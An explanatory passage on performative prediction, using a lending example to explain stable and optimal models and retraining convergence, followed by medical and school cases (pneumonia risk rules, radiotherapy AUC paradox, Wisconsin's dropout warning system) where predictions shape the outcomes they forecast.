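A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it produces itself. Writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from D, a stable model θ_PS satisfies

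θ_PS = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

The bank's stable model predicts 0.10. It is a steady state like the dieter's, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is scored on its own data:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here the distribution changes along with the model. For the bank, the average squared error of a prediction *f* on the loans it leads to is

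0.06 + 0.28*f* + 0.2*f*²

which is 0.09 at the stable prediction of 0.10. It is lowest at *f* = 0, where it equals 0.06. The optimal model therefore predicts that nobody will default, although 6 percent do. This false prediction scores better than the stable model's true one because it keeps interest rates at the basic level and makes defaults rarer.

The bank can check that a model is stable by collecting data under it, retraining, and seeing whether the new model does any better on that data. Checking that a model is optimal is harder, because the bank would have to know how every other model would perform after deployment, and it generally can't learn that from its existing loans.

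Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models cannot be very far apart if the data respond weakly to the model. In the bank's case, the two models' predictions differ by 10 percentage points. The bound allows a difference of up to 40, which is a wide margin for a default forecast.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's loss into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

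Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's loss on current data, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The bracket is the change in loss from moving the data, which they call steering.

Suppose the bank is at its stable prediction of 0.10 and considers predicting 0 instead. On current loans, of which 10 percent default, the new model's loss would be 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the old one, so a bank that tested it on past loans would reject it. But after the bank deploys the new model, defaults fall to 6 percent and the loss falls to 0.06. The change in prediction (learning) raises the loss by 0.01, and the resulting drop in defaults (steering) lowers it by 0.04.

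The errors in the table go up because ordinary retraining leaves out the steering term. Raising the prediction from 0.06 to 0.084 would have cut the error on the first batch of loans from 0.0775 to 0.0769. But the error on the next batch was 0.0849, because more borrowers defaulted and outcomes are harder to predict as the default rate approaches 50 percent.

Borrowers would welcome steering towards zero, but steering can also raise the default rate. Suppose borrowers were more sensitive to price, so that the default rate was 0.06 + 0.9*f*. The stable model would then predict a 60 percent default rate and have a loss of 0.24. Predicting no defaults would reduce the loss to 0.06. Predicting certain default would drive the default rate up to 96 percent and reduce the loss further, to 0.04. A bank that started from the stable model and kept only small changes that reduced its loss would move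 towards predicting certain default. The fundraising forecaster had the same incentive, but here acting on it would ruin borrowers.

So "optimal" refers only to the forecast's score, not to how the borrowers fare or even to the bank's profits. The score also doesn't reflect how the bank achieved it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to market power. In lending, borrowers who have other offers can turn down a punitive rate, so a bank with many competitors is less able to make its own forecasts come true.

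### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ/β

The number ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. It limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε ‖θ − φ‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When the bank raises its prediction from 0.06 to 0.084, the default rate rises by 0.0096, so 0.96 percent of borrowers move from *y* = 0 to *y* = 1, and W is 0.0096. Dividing this by the change in the prediction, 0.024, gives a sensitivity of 0.4.

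The other two numbers describe the loss. Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. When γ is large, even a slightly different model fits noticeably worse. Smoothness, β, measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. A large β means that a small change in the data can have a strong effect on the model. For squared error both numbers are 2, so the bank's retraining converges if the sensitivity is below 1.

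The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining produces from their data. On the data from φ, the loss is flat at G(φ), because G(φ) is the best fit there. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the allowed range, a similar argument works.) On the data from θ, the best fit is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope of the loss at G(φ) must then be at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ). Replacing one dataset with the other therefore changes the slope at G(φ) by at least that amount. But the two datasets are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, so by smoothness the slope can change by at most β times that. Together, the two bounds give

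‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. The bank's factor is 0.4, and the distance between its prediction and the stable value of 0.10 shrinks from 0.04 to 0.016 and then to 0.0064. After five retrainings, the distance is less than 0.001.

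This argument assumes that the bank knows the exact default rate each model produces. With a finite number of loans, retraining ends up near the stable model instead of exactly on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report that if the bank adjusts its model slightly after every loan, the model still converges when ε < γ/β, provided the adjustments get smaller over time. Generalising from a trial to a wider population is harder. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove guarantees for that case in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), but these get weaker as predictions affect more people.

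Perdomo and colleagues also simulated applicants who change their finances to suit the model. They used 18,357 records from a public credit dataset and let the simulated applicants alter three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines, without changing who defaulted. Retraining settled near the optimal model when applicants could change little, and it oscillated when they could change a lot. The theorem's threshold, γ/β, was below 0.03 here, and the only sensitivity they tried that met the condition was 0.01.

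### What happens without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions is missing. The need for a limit on sensitivity is the easiest to see. If the default rate is 0.06 + *f*, each retraining adds six percentage points to the prediction. After sixteen retrainings the bank predicts certain default, and everyone defaults. The model is then technically stable, but only because a default rate cannot go above 100 percent. In Perdomo and colleagues' version the outcome has no ceiling, so the predictions grow forever.

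Strong convexity matters even when the data barely respond to the model. Suppose a second bank offers debt advice to people it considers risky, so that its default rate is 0.51 − 0.02*f*, which has a sensitivity of only 0.02 to the prediction *f*. With squared error, retraining would quickly settle at 0.50. If the bank instead minimises the average absolute error, |*y* − *f*|, its best prediction is 0 when fewer than half the borrowers default and 1 when more than half do. Predicting 0 leads to a 51 percent default rate, so the bank retrains and predicts 1. That lowers the rate to 49 percent, so the bank goes back to predicting 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

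If the loss is not smooth, a small change in the data can cause a large change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss with a sharp kink, for which retraining alternates between two distant values. At a sensitivity of 0.4, these values are 2 and −1.25.

The sensitivity assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because decision-makers often act on thresholds. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed level. When a prediction crosses that level, the outcome jumps however small the change in the prediction, so no finite sensitivity can describe the effect.

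The effect of a threshold depends on the direction of the feedback. Suppose a lender charges a high rate when it predicts a default risk of at least 8 percent, and the basic rate otherwise. If 10 percent of borrowers default at the high rate and 6 percent at the basic rate, predictions of 10 percent and 6 percent are both stable, because each leads to the rate that makes it accurate. Two lenders with identical customers could therefore each forecast accurately for years and still disagree about how risky those customers are.

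Now suppose a lender gives debt advice when its predicted default rate is above the same threshold, and that the advice reduces defaults from 10 to 6 percent. If it predicts 0.10, it gives the advice, and 6 percent default. If it then predicts 0.06, it withholds the advice, and 10 percent default, so no single prediction matches the default rate that results from it.

### Stability by switching between models

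Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the lender choose at random between models. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the pooled data. The lender that gives advice could predict exactly 8 percent in half of all months, chosen at random, and just under 8 percent in the others. Borrowers would get advice half the time, the overall default rate would be 8 percent, and no other single prediction would do noticeably better on the pooled loans. The traffic service used the same method to make correct forecasts when drivers reacted to a threshold.

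The guarantee covers only the pooled data. The default rate is 6 percent in months with advice and 10 percent in months without it, so a lender that kept separate records for the two kinds of month would find every forecast wrong by about two percentage points. Stability of this kind means the lender has no reason to retrain on its combined records, even if its forecasts are wrong in each month.

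An earlier paper by Farina and Perdomo, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), showed that a learner can always find a mixture like this if the loss is convex, however strong or abrupt the feedback. The learner can use any updating method whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight, as many standard methods do. An even mixture of all the models it has deployed is then close to stable. But this takes many deployments, and a large platform may release a new model only a few dozen times a year, even if it collects hundreds of thousands of records a day. Farina and Perdomo's newer method needs far fewer deployments. The number grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, and no method can do much better when the required precision is high.

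They also show how the newer result fits with the older theory. If retraining's factor εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model. This holds even when the factor is exactly 1, where retraining can fail.

Just above 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, even for squared error and data that shift in proportion to the model. They also prove that in some cases the number of retrainings needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These are worst cases with many parameters. A bank with a single number to set can find its stable prediction by solving *f* = 0.06 + 0.4*f*.

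### Stable signals under strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a different approach to strong feedback. In July 2026 he showed that a small change to retraining can make it converge to something useful, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In the lending case, the default rate for applicants of type *x* would be

*s*(*x*) + *b f*(*x*)

where *s*(*x*) is the default rate at the basic interest rate, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and *b* is the strength of the feedback. The change is to add a penalty δ*f*² to the squared error. Developers often use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty holds down the predictions and with them the feedback. Each retraining now gives

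new *f*(*x*) = [*s*(*x*) + *b f*(*x*)] / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever *b* is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. The predictions end up at *s*(*x*)/(1 + δ − *b*). Every applicant's basic risk is multiplied by the same number, so the predictions stay in the right proportion to one another even though their size is wrong. This is what Hardt means by converging to the direction of the stable signal.

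Suppose 6 percent of people with irregular incomes and 3 percent of salaried people default at the basic rate, and that feedback is strong, with *b* = 1.5. The bank starts out biased in favour of people with irregular incomes, predicting a default rate of 2 percent for them and 10 percent for salaried people. Under ordinary retraining, the predictions become 9 and 18 percent, then 19.5 and 30 percent, and the gap keeps growing, with salaried people still wrongly rated as riskier. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions first become 4.5 and 9 percent. After two more rounds they are 7.8 and 7.7 percent, which puts the groups in the right order, and they settle at 12 and 6 percent, the correct ratio of two to one.

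These final predictions are still poor forecasts. At the prices they lead to, 24 percent of people with irregular incomes and 12 percent of salaried people default, in both cases twice the rate the bank predicts. The method corrects the bank's view of who is riskier, but the bank's prices still cause defaults.

The penalty raises γ from 2 to 2 + 2δ and leaves β at 2, so the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues already allows a sensitivity of up to 1 + δ. Hardt's result also describes where the predictions end up, and it holds however deployment changes the mix of applicants, provided every existing type continues to borrow. A bank that begins to refuse some types violates this requirement, because it stops learning how they would have repaid.

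Anagnostides and colleagues warn that regularisation strong enough to force convergence may remove the meaningful stable models. In the original example, with *b* = 0.4, a penalty of δ = 1 moves the prediction from 10 to 3.75 percent, while the actual default rate is 7.5 percent. A bank that knows *b* can recover the 10 percent prediction by multiplying the new one by (1 + δ − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With *b* = 1.5, the same correction turns the prediction for irregular incomes into −12 percent. The warning is justified in that case because there was no sensible stable forecast to recover.

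Hardt's simplest result also assumes that feedback is equally strong for everyone. If it isn't, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one group has a basic risk of 6 percent and feedback of 0.4. A second group has a basic risk of 5 percent but less money to spare, so its feedback is 0.6. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 10 percent for the first group and 12.5 percent for the second. The bank would consider the second group riskier because its prices raise that group's risk more. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions are 3.75 and about 3.57 percent, which restores the correct order. Hardt's formula implies that a heavier penalty reduces this distortion in general, because differences in *b* matter less when 1 + δ is large.

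The remaining assumptions are that the bank's model is flexible enough to give each type of applicant its own prediction, and that the default rate rises in a straight line with the prediction. Hardt extends the result to some curved responses, such as a straight line in the log-odds of default, and applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on their own text. A threshold in the bank's pricing would violate the straight-line assumption. Applicants who change their features without changing their risk could also violate it, since *s*(*x*) would then depend on who had learned to look like type *x*.

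When only the ranking matters, Hardt proposes rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining instead of using the penalty. The ranking then converges to that of the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength, as long as the feedback is the same for everyone and the starting predictions are not exactly opposite to the signal. Convergence is slow when feedback dominates. This method would be more useful to a website that sorts articles than to a bank, which needs actual probabilities to set its prices.

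### Measuring the feedback from two updates

For a bank that wants to know what its prices do, the most useful part of Hardt's paper is a way to calculate *b* from two consecutive retrainings. The original bank's predictions went from 0.06 to 0.084 and then to 0.0936. The basic risk is the same in both rounds and cancels out when one subtracts, so the second change is *b* times the first:

*b* = (0.0936 − 0.084) / (0.084 − 0.06) = 0.0096 / 0.024 = 0.4

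With a penalty, the bank would multiply this ratio by 1 + δ. It can then calculate the basic risk, 0.084 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.06, and the stable prediction, 0.06/(1 − 0.4) = 0.10, without retraining again. It also learns that its own prices account for four of the ten percentage points. Its accurate forecasts at the stable point would not have revealed this.

The calculation works because each new model changes the interest rate while the borrowers stay the same, so retraining acts as an experiment on prices. Once a bank reaches its stable prediction, retraining no longer changes the rate, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. To learn *b*, the bank would have to change its prediction on purpose. If it predicted 5 percent for a while, the default rate would be 8 percent instead of 10, and dividing the 0.02 change in defaults by the 0.05 change in the prediction again gives 0.4.

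Hardt's formula uses exact default rates, but a real bank has to estimate them. In this example, the bank would need about 28,000 loans per round to measure *b* with a standard error of 0.1, because the default rates it compares differ by about one percentage point. It would also have to wait for those loans to be repaid or default before each retraining.

Waiting creates a further problem, since the economy may change in the meantime. Suppose a mild recession raises the basic risk from 6 to 6.6 percent between the two rounds. The second retraining then gives 0.066 + 0.4 × 0.084 = 0.0996, and the formula gives

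*b* = (0.0996 − 0.084) / 0.024 = 0.65

The bank would attribute part of the recession's effect to its own prices. It would estimate the basic risk at 4.5 percent and the stable prediction at almost 12.9 percent, when the correct figures are now 6.6 and 11 percent. A recovery that lowered the basic risk by just under one percentage point would instead make the feedback appear to be zero.

Drift interferes less with convergence. Hardt shows that if the feedback stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin, the starting model's influence still fades with retraining, and the model converges if the basic risk and the feedback do. But the bank can't separate feedback from drift using two consecutive updates unless it also assumes something about how the basic risk changes. It could avoid that assumption by using two models in the same month, each for a randomly chosen half of its applicants. A recession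 would raise defaults in both halves, and if it raised them equally, any difference in defaults between them would be the effect of the bank's prices.

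## Hospital and school risk scores that trigger help

A bank's high risk score raises the borrower's interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hospitals and schools predict bad outcomes in order to prevent them, so a high score there should make the outcome less likely. But these models are trained on records of people whom staff were already helping, so they can give low risk scores to people who would do badly without that help.

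In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program, which learned readable rules, inferred that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the patients in the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The program had estimated P(death | asthma) under the usual care, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

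The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. AUC is a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they worried about similar rules they couldn't see. For example, if doctors also gave pregnant women more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send those women home.

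Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11 percent of whom died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each one. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. It also learned the asthma pattern and rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others. The researchers suspect these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

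They propose repairing the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it by hand. This removes the dangerous advice, but someone still has to decide how high the risk should be, and the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Deleting the curve might also leave part of the pattern in place, because the data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which many of the same patients would have.

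If a hospital had used the faulty model, the mistake would have shown up in its statistics, because patients rated as safe would have died at home. A model retrained on those deaths would send asthmatics back to intensive care, where they would do well, and the next model might send them home again. The lender that kept switching its debt advice on and off had the same problem. Other models can harm patients without becoming less accurate.

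### When accuracy rises because patients die

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the clinic decides to reserve it for those most likely to survive six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the clinic stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. The clinic now treats the patients who don't benefit instead of those who would.

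Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing tumours, but raises six-month survival for patients with fast-growing ones from 20 to 40 percent.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survivors before the model | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix to their preprint. It gives

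before: ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

after: ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71

The model appears to perform better after twenty more patients die, because it still ranks the two groups in the same order and the gap between them has grown.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC never falls in cases like this one, where a clinic treats only patients with a good prognosis and the treatment harms neither group. The proof assumes that the clinic previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The result holds however accurate the model was at first, so a good score on past patients doesn't show that the model is safe to use. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

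A fall in accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose another clinic with the same kinds of patients has never offered radiotherapy. Without it, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 20 with fast-growing tumours survive. The clinic then starts giving radiotherapy to the patients with the worst prognosis. Twenty more of them survive, but the model's AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would keep the first clinic's model and withdraw the second's.

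A reviewer has to know whose treatment changed to interpret a change in AUC. Under the assumptions of the proof, only one group's treatment changes, so a higher AUC means either that the group with the better prognosis improved or that the other group got worse.

| Policy before the model | Patients treated after | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
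| Treat everyone | Good prognosis only | harmful | beneficial |
| Treat no one | Good prognosis only | beneficial | harmful |
| Treat everyone | Poor prognosis only | beneficial | harmful |
| Treat no one | Poor prognosis only | harmful | beneficial |

Real clinics seldom treat everyone or no one, and their mix of patients changes over time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this method only for judging whether a model already in use has done harm, not for approving new ones.

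### Calibration and retraining

A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones. Checking calibration would reveal the first clinic's mistake, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent now survive. But the usual response is to retrain the model. The new model correctly predicts 20 percent, the clinic continues to withhold treatment, and the model is now performatively stable.

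In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loop involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical hospital, doctors do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 percent. A model predicts 9 percent survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors refuse ECMO to such patients, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0 percent. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's doctors won't find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that such predictions prevent doctors from learning even when they don't change the outcome. When a patient dies without ECMO, the record doesn't show whether ECMO could have saved them.

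Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated before release and stays calibrated afterwards without retraining, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. In their setting with two groups, each group's prediction equals its survival rate under both the old policy and the new one, so the group's survival rate did not change. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect on survival.

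They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is too strong, because a treatment can have effects the model doesn't predict. Suppose the first clinic had instead stopped treating slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 percent and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. Reducing overtreatment was the clinic's original aim.

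The result is also weaker when many kinds of patient share the same prediction, because a new policy could help some of them and harm others. If the effects cancelled out, the model would stay calibrated.

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring AI tools after release focuses mostly on predictive performance. Regulators could also ask hospitals to track treatments and patient outcomes, but comparing outcomes before and after release would also pick up the effects of any other changes made at the same time. The best test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the tool and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others.

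Few tools have been rigorously tested in this way. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* notes that hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which warns staff that a patient may be getting worse. Yet a systematic review of such warning scores found only one trial that randomised individual patients, and that trial found no significant effect on transfers to intensive care.

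A hospital could also build a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the example, this would show that radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing tumours. But a model could not learn the 20 percent survival rate from the first clinic's records, because that clinic had always treated everyone.

### Separating a prediction's effect from the risk it predicts

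A school that gives its students risk scores has a similar gap in its records, because it never sees how a student would have done with a different score. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when data can fill this gap. The quantity they want to estimate is

E[Y | *x*, do(*ŷ*)]

Here *x* is a student's features, *ŷ* is the prediction and Y is the outcome. The expression is the average outcome for students with features *x* if the school gave them the prediction *ŷ*, whatever its model would normally predict. A school that knew this average for each *x* and *ŷ* could plug in a new model's predictions and calculate the resulting outcomes, on average, before using the model. The approach assumes that the model doesn't change who the students are, and that it affects each student only through that student's own prediction.

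If the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, the data cannot determine this quantity. Suppose a school predicts the risk of dropping out from *x*, the share of school days a student misses, and always sets *ŷ* = 2*x*. It then finds that students drop out at a rate of 1.5*x*. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly:

| Explanation | Dropout rate | Rate for a student who misses 20% of days but gets a score of 0 |
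|---|---|---|
| Scores have no effect | 1.5*x* | 30% |
| High scores bring help | 2*x* − 0.25*ŷ* | 40% |
| High scores discourage students | *x* + 0.25*ŷ* | 20% |

Data from more students wouldn't help distinguish these explanations, because students with the same attendance all have the same score. The lender could measure its feedback from successive retrainings because each one changed its predictions, but this school has used only one model.

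Including the scores as an extra input can make forecasts worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated outcomes for people in a census dataset and trained a program on both features and predictions. It attributed the whole outcome to the predictions. When the researchers switched to a new model, this program forecast outcomes less accurately than one trained on the features alone. In the school's case, such a program might learn that the dropout rate is 0.75*ŷ, which would imply that giving every student a score of zero would eliminate dropouts.

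A program that ignores the predictions also makes errors. Suppose the outcome is *s*(*x*) + *bŷ* plus noise, where *b* is the strength of the feedback, as it was for the lender. A program learns to forecast outcomes from *x* alone while the old model is in use, and then the school switches to a new model. Even with unlimited data, the forecasts will be off by *b* times the difference between the two models' predictions. If *d*² is the average squared difference between those predictions, then

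(γ/2) *b*²*d*² ≤ increase in loss ≤ (β/2) *b*²*d*²

where γ and β are the strong convexity and smoothness of the loss, as in the lender's case. For squared error both are 2, so the increase is exactly *b*²*d*². The lower bound shows that the error is unavoidable unless there is no feedback or the two models make the same predictions. If *b* is −0.25 and the new model's scores are all 20 percentage points higher, for example, every forecast will be too high by five points.

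### Three conditions that reveal the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect of a prediction can be recovered. The simplest is when the model adds some randomness to its predictions. Suppose the school randomly gives students who miss 20 percent of days a score of either 30 or 50 percent. If 32.5 percent of the students with the lower score and 27.5 percent of those with the higher score drop out, the higher score reduced the dropout rate by five percentage points, so *b* = −0.05/0.20 = −0.25.

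This method needs no assumption about the shape of the effect, but it requires that, for each kind of student, the old model sometimes gave predictions like those the new model would give. In the simulations, adding a small amount of random noise to the predictions was enough, and some institutions might add noise anyway to protect people's privacy. But for a bank, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think lending regulations currently rule out.

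A model without randomness can also reveal its effect if it is more complicated than the relationship it predicts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterised. Suppose that, apart from the effect of the score, the dropout rate rises in a straight line with absences, but the school's model uses a curve, *ŷ* = *x* + 2*x*². If the true rate is 2*x* − 0.25*ŷ*, the records will show

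1.75*x* − 0.5*x*²

Any curvature in the outcomes must have come from the scores. The analyst can divide −0.5 by 2 to get *b* = −0.25, and then recover the 2*x*.

This calculation assumes that the score's effect is proportional to the score and adds to the effect of absences. The analyst must also know that the direct relationship between absences and dropping out is a straight line. That is harder to justify, because developers often use a complicated model when the outcomes looked complicated. If the risk of dropping out does curve with absences, the analyst will mistakenly attribute that curve to the scores.

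The effect can also be visible when the model sorts people into categories. Students just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike but get different labels. If outcomes jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause, provided nothing else changes abruptly there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. To extend the result to people far from the cut-off, the analyst must assume that the label's effect is the same for everyone. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, reports that Gallo and colleagues used this design in hospitals and estimated less escalation of care near the threshold for deterioration alerts.

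All of these methods need a record of the prediction each person received. An institution that keeps the old model and its inputs could recalculate the predictions later, but it could not recover any random noise it had added to them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions that were in use when the data were collected.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

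Wisconsin's education department did keep such records. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. Each year DEWS used more than 40 features, such as attendance, test scores and family income, to estimate every middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools prioritize the high-risk group, about 11 percent of students.

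In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined about 215,000 students who had received scores from the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in eighth grade. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. DEWS ranked students well, but these rates don't show whether its labels helped them.

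The system's AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 its developers had expected, and its scores overstated students' risk of dropping out. Both results would appear if the scores prompted effective help, because some students who would otherwise have dropped out would graduate. They would also appear if the system were simply less accurate than the developers had hoped.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the labels' effect by comparing students on either side of the cut-offs. DEWS labels a student high-risk if their score plus a margin of about 0.03 is below a threshold of 0.785, and low-risk if their score minus the margin is above it. With a margin of exactly 0.03, a student who scores 0.754 is high-risk and one who scores 0.756 is moderate-risk, although their chances of graduating are practically the same. The researchers took students whose score, after adding or subtracting the margin, was within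 0.01 of the threshold. They fitted a straight line on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold.

| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |

Both estimates suggest that a higher-risk label helps, but both are compatible with no effect or a small harmful one. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the study would have needed roughly four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that size.

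The comparison seems sound. Scores did not bunch on one side of the threshold, and students on the two sides had similar attendance, family incomes and rates of disability. The estimate for the high-risk label depends somewhat on the range of scores included around the threshold. Halving the range raises the estimate to 5.7 points and doubling it lowers the estimate to 2.4, and both intervals include zero.

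Even the top of the interval, 11.6 points, is much too small to explain the largest underestimates of students' chances of graduating. White students with an 80 percent graduation rate had scores of only about 0.35, while non-White students with the same rate had scores closer to 0.6. Most of the underestimation is therefore probably ordinary prediction error. It could also affect who gets help, because a school that started with the lowest scores would reach White students before equally at-risk non-White students.

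### What the Wisconsin comparison could miss

The estimates measure only the effect of the label on students near a cut-off. A counsellor who ranks students by score would treat students with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 almost identically, so DEWS could help many students without producing any jump at the threshold.

The comparison could also make the labels look more effective than they are. If a counsellor has time for only twenty students, helping one just inside the high-risk group may mean neglecting one just outside it. Graduation rates would then jump at the threshold even if no more students graduated overall. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a prediction about one person never affects another person's outcome.

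Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test that could detect effects of the scores as well as the labels. DEWS used newly trained models every year, so students with the same features could get slightly different scores in different years. They trained one program to predict graduation from students' features and another that also used the students' DEWS scores and labels. The second was no more accurate, and both had an average squared error of 0.052.

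This is weak evidence that the scores had no effect. Suppose scores for otherwise identical students varied between years with a standard deviation of 0.05, and *b* was −0.25. Knowing the score would then reduce the average squared error by only 0.25² × 0.05², or about 0.00016, too little to show up reliably in errors reported to three decimal places. Perdomo and colleagues also warn that the differences between yearly models may not have been random enough for the test to work.

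If the labels really had little effect, it could be because schools did nothing different for high-risk students or because the help they offered didn't work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students then received. Logging predictions makes it possible to estimate their effect, but explaining it also requires records of the help.

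### Helping whole schools

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin may not need individual scores. They trained a model using only information about schools and districts, and compared it with one that also used information about each student. Each model identified the 11 percent of students it rated most at risk. Of these students, 68 percent of those chosen by the school-based model graduated, compared with 61 percent of those chosen by the individual model. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points in both groups, using either model would lead to the same number of additional graduates.

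The argument depends on help being equally effective in the two groups, which the study could not test. Students chosen by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they might need less help to graduate, but that is a guess. The school-based model also misses struggling students in successful schools. About 10 percent of students in the test data were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90 percent.

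The school-based approach allows more kinds of help, such as smaller classes or better facilities. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

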